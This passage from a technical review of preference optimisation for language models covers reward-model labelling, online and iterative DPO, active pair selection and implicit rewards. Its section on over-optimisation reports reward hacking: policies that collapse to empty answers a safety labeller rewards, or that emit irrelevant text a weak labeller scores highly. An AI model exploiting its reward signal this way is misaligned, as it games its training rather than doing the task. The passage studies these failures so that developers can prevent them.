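Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model helps because comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. Their reward model was also 14 times the size of the policy, which could explain the gains just as well. But when they trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, its win rate on dialogues, as scored by the AI judge, rose from 52.8% with the human-labelled data to 70.3% with RSO, so the reward model doesn't need to be larger than the policy to help. On summaries, the win rate rose only from 85.0% to 86.0%.

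RSO may do better partly because its pairs contain more high-scoring responses. Liu and colleagues also ran a knockout tournament among all 64 SFT samples, in which the winner of each pair is paired again. Training on the tournament's pairs gave a win rate of 71.1% on summaries, as rated by the AI judge. This was close to RSO's 71.9%, although the tournament isn't designed to match the optimal policy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later multi-step form of rejection sampling, by Xiong and colleagues, that improved on both DPO and RSO.

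### Best against worst

A simpler method has no acceptance rule. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Pan and colleagues used a reward model in much the same way for their graded datasets.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses makes the labels more reliable if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The reward model then orders 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' models. If each pair is instead the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses, the label is right about 92% of the time, because a large difference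 in scores is rarely due to error alone.

The same selection also amplifies the effect of any systematic bias in the reward model. In this example, error accounts for half of the average score difference, so if that error is actually a bias toward long answers, the chosen responses will be much longer than the rejected ones. Some recipes, including Olmo 3's, therefore add a length limit. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops every pair whose responses differ by more than 100 words, so that the two responses differ in quality but as little as possible in length.

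### Filtered DPO

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model only to discard pairs. Before each pass through the data, the policy generates a new response to every prompt. If the reward model scores that response above the pair's chosen response, the method permanently removes the pair. The remaining pairs keep their original labels, and the policy never trains on the new responses, so a reward model error can remove a useful pair but can't add a bad one.

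The filter becomes stricter as the policy improves, but it can remove a lot from the start. If the policy itself wrote both responses in a pair, a third response will outscore both of them one time in three. If the chosen response was the best of 16, a new one will beat it only about one time in 17. (Both figures assume that the same reward model labelled the pairs.)

Morimura and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A quarter of the responses came from the original dataset, which they treated as high-quality, and the SFT model generated the rest. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8% for helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness. The results were generally worse when they dropped a pair only if the policy's response won by some margin.

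They reason that DPO makes poor chosen responses more probable at the expense of good ones. This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, because the filter would remove many of the pairs from weak models that improved their policies. The two studies used very different data and models. In Geng and colleagues' pairs, the chosen response differed from the rejected one in a consistent direction, while a mixed dataset may contain poor chosen responses that differ in no useful way. The filter doesn't use the rejected response, so it can't distinguish these cases.

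### Choosing prompts by preference variance

A reward model can also help a developer decide which prompts are worth labelling. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, score them, and convert each difference in scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. The preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

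PVar = average over pairs of (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)²

The variance runs from 0, when all responses get the same reward, to nearly 0.25, when the reward model is almost certain about every pair. For the three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.69 and 0.65, and the variance is 0.02. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" would have low variance because the responses are nearly identical. A question about hacking a computer would have high variance because some responses refuse and others comply.

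Preference variance differs from the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Five responses with scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a gap of 10 and a preference variance of 0.10. Scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 have a gap of only 8 but twice the preference variance. Preference variance therefore gives less weight to a single outlier, which might be the reward model's mistake.

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, computed from the policy's implicit rewards. This seems to conflict with the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero and every prompt therefore has zero variance, yet DPO's gradient weight is 0.5 for every pair. A second theorem computes the variance from the reward model's scores instead and adds terms for the mismatch between those scores and the implicit rewards. Those terms can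 be large early in training, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on half of the prompts from each of two datasets, with the best and worst of five responses to each prompt as the pair. Models trained on the half with the highest variance had length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than those of models trained on a random half. Training on the half with the lowest variance gave win rates only 0.1 to 0.9 points lower than training on a random half. On two other datasets, selecting by variance beat selecting by the largest score gap by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and a reward model with 1 billion parameters chose prompts about as well as one with 8 billion.

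The possible savings on labels are more interesting than these small gains. Training on UltraFeedback's original pairs for only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. GPT-4 produced the original labels, which Guo and colleagues describe as human. The experiment still suggests that a developer could score cheap samples first and then pay for labels on a fraction of the prompts.

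### The same prompts under two reward models

Meng and colleagues' public models provide a natural experiment on how much the choice of reward model matters. Their method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. It uses the average log probability per token as the implicit reward, and requires the chosen response to lead by at least a fixed amount γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y₊|) · log π(y₊|x) − (β/|y₋|) · log π(y₋|x) − γ )

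A reward model called PairRM first labelled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback's prompts. The training was repeated in July 2024 with labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, apparently on the same responses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries.

| Method | Labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
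|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 55.7 |

Switching the labeller from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 9.0. Switching from DPO to SimPO added 4.4 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's. Changing the labeller therefore helped more than changing the loss, and DPO with ArmoRM beat SimPO with PairRM on all three chat measures. Seven other training methods also improved with ArmoRM's labels, by 1.0 to 11.2 points.

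The comparison is partly confounded because Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's β from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3. ArmoRM may also share some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. But Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, after SimPO training on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled.

Neither reward model prevented a large drop in grade-school maths (GSM8K). Meng and colleagues traced much of the drop to the learning rate. In a separate evaluation, the starting model scored 78.5 on maths and the released SimPO model scored 57.4, but a SimPO model trained at half the learning rate scored 77.0. Halving the rate also cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 44.6%, about as much as the stronger reward model had added.

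### What a binary label discards

DPO uses only the order of a reward model's scores. A response with a reward of 1.0 should beat one with 0.8 in 55% of comparisons, and one with 0.2 in 69%. But the reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as better, so DPO trains on both pairs as if that response would always win.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a simplified case where no response appears in more than one pair and training can adjust each response separately. They prove that DPO then keeps widening the margin without limit, whatever the value of β. A larger β only slows the widening.

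The alternative is to train on the score difference. With r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two responses and m for DPO's margin between them, the loss is

(r₁ − r₂ − m)²

The squared loss reaches its minimum when the policy's implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the reward model's scores. If both example pairs have reached a margin of 0.3, DPO keeps raising both margins with the same weight of 0.426, while the squared loss lowers the first to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.8. The squared loss also limits the harm when the reward model puts two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, because the target margin between them is small.

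In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) built a reinforcement learning algorithm from this loss. They compared it with DPO on the same data, which paired the best and worst of five Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses as scored by ArmoRM. After one round, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO. The raw win rates were almost the same (41.8% and 41.6%), as were the Arena-Hard scores (34.5% and 34.0%).

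The size of the difference may matter little in this test because best-against-worst selection makes most of the differences large. The gains were bigger on Reddit summaries, where Gao, Chang and colleagues sampled both responses at random and kept generating new pairs during training. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, REBEL's win rate was 55.1%, compared with 47.2% for DPO with binary labels from the same reward model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the win rates were 70.2% for REBEL and 63.1% for DPO.

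Fisch and colleagues apply the squared loss to scores that they compute once, before training, and call the method reward model distillation. They also propose a cautious version for cases where no single reward model is trustworthy. They train several reward models, match the policy to whichever one it already fits best, and penalise it for moving away from the reference model. They show that the exact form of this version maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable reward model in the set.

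To test it, they built datasets of 30,000 Reddit summary pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across datasets. The labels agreed with the study's own reference reward model, but the selection of pairs made length look more or less desirable than it was. For the cautious version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. Distillation, especially in its cautious form, did about as well as DPO when the data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased.

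### How far the policy can exploit the reward model

If a reward model selects the pairs, one can see DPO as a way to optimise that reward model with less computation. Fisch and colleagues' theory supports this view: when the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises the squared loss is the one reinforcement learning would ideally find for that reward model. The policy then inherits the reward model's errors along with what it gets right. The summaries that Liu and colleagues' reward model scored highly but people did not favour are a small example.

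Using the reward model only once, before training, may also be safer. If the reward model overrates some odd kind of text during PPO, the policy gets rewarded for it, writes more of it, and gets rewarded again. This loop can't start with a fixed dataset. If the SFT model writes such text once in 10,000 responses, and five responses are sampled per prompt, such text would appear for only about one prompt in 2,000. The scored responses also stay close to ordinary SFT output, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable.

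That protection covers mistakes the SFT model rarely triggers, but not a common bias such as a preference for length, which affects thousands of pairs at once. A fixed dataset also doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point. In Gao, Chang and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO on a fixed set of human labels ended with a KL divergence of 64.3 from the SFT model, compared with 27.2 for PPO. The reward model scored the two policies almost equally (2.40 and 2.37), but GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human references only 53.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO's. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two divergences were about equal, so DPO doesn't always drift further. When it does, a reward model that scored only the original responses can't correct it.

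## Online DPO, which needs a labeller during training

The pipelines described so far collect all their preference pairs before DPO starts. Online DPO instead samples new responses from the policy during training and has a labeller compare them. This keeps the pairs close to the policy's current outputs, but the labeller is needed throughout training, and the policy has many chances to find responses that the labeller misjudges.

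### Why fixed pairs go stale

Responses written by another model differ from the policy's own from the start, though SFT on them narrows the difference. But Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that even when the SFT model wrote every response in the dataset, training changes the policy while the data stay the same.

In the experiment above where DPO reached a KL divergence of 64.3 from the SFT model, a typical response from the trained policy was about 10²⁸ times as probable under that policy as under the SFT model, so no sample of practical size from the SFT model would contain such a response. The labels on the old pairs are still correct, but the pairs no longer cover the responses the policy generates. If training has doubled the length of the policy's answers, for example, a dataset of short answers gives little information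 about which long answers are good.

### The online loop

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a reward model score them.
3. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Take one DPO step on these pairs.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

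An AI judge can replace the reward model. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and the reference model usually remains the SFT model. The policy now affects the loss through both the probabilities it assigns and the responses it samples. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect of sampling when they compute the gradient, so each step treats the sampled pair like any other training data.

Human labelling is hardly practical during training. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in the policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which required about 256,000 samples. At a dollar per label, human labelling would cost $256,000, and training would have to stop 2,000 times to wait for the labels. An AI judge at less than a cent per label would cost under $2,560 and return each label immediately.

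### Labelling in rounds

Iterative DPO updates the data less often. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a common version, in which developers split the prompts into several subsets. In each round they freeze the policy, sample responses to one subset, label them with a reward model and train on the resulting pairs. The next round starts from the updated policy.

Training in rounds leaves time for human labelling. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 2 and Claude collected human preferences in weekly batches, though they used them for reinforcement learning. In iterative DPO, developers more often fit a preference model to existing pairs and use it to label new ones. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that this consistently beats DPO on fixed pairs, but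 that the repeated sampling and labelling take a lot of computation.

The policy doesn't need new pairs at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that wrote the responses. A program checked the answers to maths problems, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers to chat prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged responses on the two chat benchmarks.

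| Sampling copy updated | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

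The offline pairs also came from the starting model, so stale data, rather than another model's style, explains the gap between online and offline DPO. On maths, a rule supplied the labels, so a learned labeller's quirks can't explain the gap there either. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 30 points to 22, which is still large. Updating every 100 steps was enough for maths. In a human-labelled pipeline, that would remove most of the waiting but would not reduce the number of labels needed.

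*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) also fixed the number of labels, in an experiment on protein structures. Online and offline DPO did about equally well with 100 labels. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average TM-score of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match between two structures), while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many labels it had. The experiment used only one protein, but it suggests that more labels on stale responses may add very little.

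### The first experiment with an AI judge

Guo and colleagues introduced online DPO with an AI judge in early 2024, when others had already used reward models to label new responses. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small model from Google, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel its preference for a position. Offline DPO used the human labels that came with each dataset. Human raters then compared the best policy from each method:

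| Task | Online DPO wins (%) | Tie (%) | Offline DPO wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

On the summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps and kept improving. Its responses were longer, which raters tend to like, but they scored higher than other methods' responses of the same length.

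The comparison changed the labeller as well as the responses, and the labeller mattered a great deal. In repeats of the summary experiment with smaller labellers, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro, fell from 82% with PaLM 2-L to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Fresh responses labelled by PaLM 2-XS, which is no larger than the policy, therefore did no better than old responses labelled by humans. Human raters scored the two policies almost equally, at 3.41 out of 5 for online DPO and 3.46 for offline DPO.

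A reward model also did worse as the labeller than the large judge did. Guo and colleagues labelled online pairs with their reinforcement learning baseline's reward model, which had learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's own labels. Their explanation is that a reward model trained on old responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The reward model may also have learned the judge's preferences imperfectly.

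An AI judge is also easier to redirect. When the researchers asked it to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Their quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26, still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

### A few trusted labels to keep the reward model current

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, propose a compromise for developers who want human labels but can't afford one for every pair. Discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO) uses a discriminator, normally a reward model, for most of the labelling, and keeps retraining it on a small number of trusted labels:

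1. Train the policy and the reward model on a small set of trusted labels.
2. Sample pairs from the policy, label them with the reward model and take DPO steps.
3. At intervals, select some of the recent pairs, typically those that the reward model scores most nearly equally, and send them to the trusted labeller.
4. Update the reward model with the new labels, train the policy on them too, and return to step 2.

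In the main experiments, the reward model supplied 16 to 32 labels for every new trusted one. The trusted labels came from programs, GPT-4 or another reward model, not from people. This let the researchers measure the reward model's accuracy exactly, but the experiments did not test the method with inconsistent human labellers.

Four of the tasks were artificial, such as writing a 50-token text with as many different nouns as possible. With a reward model trained once on 50,000 labels, online DPO beat ordinary DPO on the same labels in all four. But the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell during training, and at some points it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. D2PO's reward model stayed well above chance and sometimes improved, although it had far fewer labels. In a task that rewarded the use of certain words, online DPO with only trusted labels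 needed 300 new labels to reach a score that D2PO reached with about 100. D2PO had no clear advantage on arithmetic.

On UltraFeedback prompts, with 500 new labels from GPT-4, D2PO got higher GPT-4 scores than the alternatives. It had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2, which Singhal and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the benchmark and the labellers they treated as correct.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, later compared D2PO with online DPO labelled by PairRM, a ready-made reward model with 0.4 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

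| Labeller | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| D2PO's own discriminator | 20.10 | 21.95 | 22.03 |

The paper gives the policy as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the PairRM figures are identical to those it reports for Zephyr-7B, an older and weaker model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.92 before any training and 33.17 after three rounds with PairRM. The comparison may therefore have been between two different models, which would make the near-tie uninformative. If it used Zephyr throughout, the near-tie means that training a discriminator brought no benefit over using a small existing one. A better ready-made labeller did help in Bai and colleagues' own method, which is online DPO with a bonus for unfamiliar responses. Replacing PairRM with the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 35.5% to 41.8%.

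### Does it help to choose which pairs to label?

If labels are scarce, a developer might use them on the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared this active selection with random selection, using the same number of labels for both. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

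The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for 625 steps with three random seeds. The labellers were three reward models (a weak one based on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 and the safety model Beaver-7B) and three sizes of GPT-5. The labeller used to train each policy also measured its win rate against its SFT model. To detect damage that the labeller might miss, the researchers tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

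Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeller and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some of the larger differences were:

| Task | Labeller | Policy | Win rate, random / active (%) | Change in benchmark accuracy, random / active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 / 66.4 | +0.5 / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9 / 75.9 | −9.6 / +0.1 |
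| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 / 97.4 | −12.4 / −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 / 72.0 | −1.6 / −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 / 43.9 | +1.1 / −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 / 61.5 | −9.4 / −9.5 |

The accuracy losses of nine points or more vary so much between seeds that they probably reflect one run in three collapsing completely. Active selection avoided these losses for Gemma-2B on harmlessness but not for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. Each cycle of sampling and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

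The result may not extend to other ways of choosing pairs. Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, but a large difference in implicit reward means the policy already ranks the two responses decisively. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that selecting the largest differences did worse than random selection and selecting the smallest did better. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM in place of human labellers. Over three rounds, random selection improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while selecting the smallest differences kept improving it.

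The policy's ranking matched PairRM's label for only 54 to 55% of the pairs with small differences, compared with 61 to 63% of those with large ones. Labels on the pairs with small differences therefore gave the policy more new information. People may find these pairs harder to judge, but using a reward model in their place can't show whether they do. Singhal and colleagues selected pairs by their reward model's uncertainty instead of the policy's, and generally found that this performed about the same as random selection.

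### How a policy exploits its labeller

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the labeller keeps rising while its real quality falls. Online DPO, like PPO, is vulnerable to a feedback loop in which the policy produces more and more of whatever the labeller overrates.

In the earlier example, the SFT model wrote one odd kind of text once in 10,000 responses. Suppose the labeller gives such text a reward 1 higher than everything else. With β = 0.1, the odds of such text under the optimal policy are exp(10), or about 22,000, times the odds under the SFT model, so the optimal policy would write it 69% of the time.

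*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect for policies trained against a fixed reward model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance from the start.

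DPO follows the same curve, even on fixed pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. They used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin, held up better than DPO.

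The decline in offline DPO must have a different cause, because no labeller scores new responses during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this decline as overfitting to the dataset and distinguishes it from exploiting a reward model's errors. Online DPO avoids training on stale pairs but exposes the policy to the labeller's errors.

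Oh and colleagues' runs contain a plain example. They trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with Beaver-7B as the labeller and checked 16 responses at intervals:

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate according to Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | over 70% |

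An empty answer can't be harmful, so a safety model may well score it above a risky one. With DeBERTa as the labeller, a Llama-3.2-3B policy learned to write irrelevant text instead. For example, it answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that Trump had won a fair election.

### Remedies

Refreshing the labeller has the best support. D2PO refreshes it with new trusted labels. For reinforcement learning, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds in which the reward model learns from the latest policy's responses. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most robust, though it limited how much the policy could improve.

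A stronger labeller may also help. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, no policy trained with a GPT-5 judge lost more than about 0.1 points of benchmark accuracy on average. But the GPT-5 runs also used a lower learning rate, which may have contributed. Skywork, a strong reward model, did not prevent collapses on UltraFeedback.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The labeller's score is a poor guide to quality, since Beaver-7B still favoured Gemma-2B's responses when they were empty. A separate judge or benchmark is more likely to detect the decline.

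*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO with unreliable labels improved on the SFT model only when a large β held the policy close to the reference model, but that this also kept the policy from improving much. Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, by contrast, found no general benefit from raising β, perhaps because their label errors were random. *BPO* (2024) suggests measuring the policy's distance from the model that generated the current samples instead of from a fixed reference model. The policy can then keep changing over many rounds while staying close to its latest labelled responses.

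Developers can also mix older responses into the online data. In each of Bai and colleagues' rounds, PairRM ranked one new response alongside the two already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three formed the pair. If each response were equally likely to rank first, second or third, a third of the pairs would contain no new text. Mixing in older responses limits how quickly the policy can fill the data with a new kind of response, but it doesn't correct the labels, because a new response that PairRM overrates still becomes the chosen one. The paper's main comparisons all use the same mixture, so they don't measure how much the older responses help.

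## Whether the trained policy can replace the reward model as labeller

Most of these pipelines use a labeller that is separate from the policy. A DPO-trained policy can also act as the labeller without further training, because its implicit reward can score any response. A developer could have the policy write new responses, rank them by implicit reward and train on the resulting pairs, without a reward model or an AI judge.

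### Scoring two responses

The implicit reward needs two log probabilities for each response, one from the policy and one from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has written two answers to the same prompt:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 tokens, 400 characters | 350 tokens, 1,400 characters |
| Log probability under the policy | −110 | −385 |
| Log probability under the reference model | −130 | −420 |
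| Log ratio | 20 | 35 |
| Implicit reward | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The long answer scores higher and would become the chosen response, even though training has raised its log probability by only 0.1 per token, compared with 0.2 for the short answer. A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so small gains add up over a long text.

Dividing by the number of tokens, as Olmo 3's loss does, would reverse the ranking. So would a penalty for each character:

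score = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − α · (length of y)

With α = 0.002, the short answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.7. Without the reference model, the short answer would score higher (−110 against −385) simply because every additional token makes a text less probable.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, meaning those from an ordinary separate reward model. They trained both kinds on the same pairs, starting from the same language models. The training data came from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues or Chatbot Arena. The researchers then measured how often each reward ranked the chosen response higher, first on held-out pairs from the same dataset and then on five other datasets. Averaged over the three training datasets,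 the accuracies (%) were:

| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| All three | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

The explicit reward models and the implicit reward were equally accurate on familiar data. On the other datasets, the implicit reward was about 3 points less accurate on average, and Lin and colleagues report a largest gap of 7%. The change of dataset lowered accuracy much more than the choice of reward did, by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones. Even the explicit models disagreed with a third of the labels on unfamiliar data.

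The gap also varied with the data. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback. When it was trained on Anthropic's dialogues, its implicit reward was about 5 points less accurate than the explicit one on the Arena votes.

These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

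The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new responses labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the initial DPO, and rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. The policy's own labels were therefore useful, but they improved the win rate by little more than a quarter as much as the explicit reward's labels did.

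### Why wording affects the implicit reward

One proposed explanation is that a policy must learn to write good responses, while a reward model only has to recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. It proves that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if the probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the policy could rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 45 million attempts.

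One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly with its implicit reward, even though it never generated a valid route itself. An explicit reward model ranked 98.0% correctly.

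Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's greater reliance on specific wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from an internal representation of the whole text. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises one response's score usually raises the scores of its paraphrases. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others.

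Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the policy answers "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.3, "No" with 0.1 and "Never" with 0.1. The only training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If training adjusts only the output layer, a small step of size s raises the unnormalised score of "Yes" by s, lowers that of "No" by s and leaves the other scores unchanged. After normalisation, the log probability of "Yes" has risen by 0.6s, while those of "Sure" and "Never" have each fallen by 0.4s. "Sure" and "Never" therefore get the same implicit reward, although one means yes and the other means no.

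Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses. If the internal representations stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on words that were not in the training pairs remains at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank those words correctly if its representations separate them by meaning. They also cite an earlier proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same. The implicit reward's weakness is therefore with new responses, which a labeller has to score.

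In a test with full sentences, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, which is worse than chance.

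Ordinary preference data produced smaller differences in most cases. The next experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to maths problems:

| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit (%) | Explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
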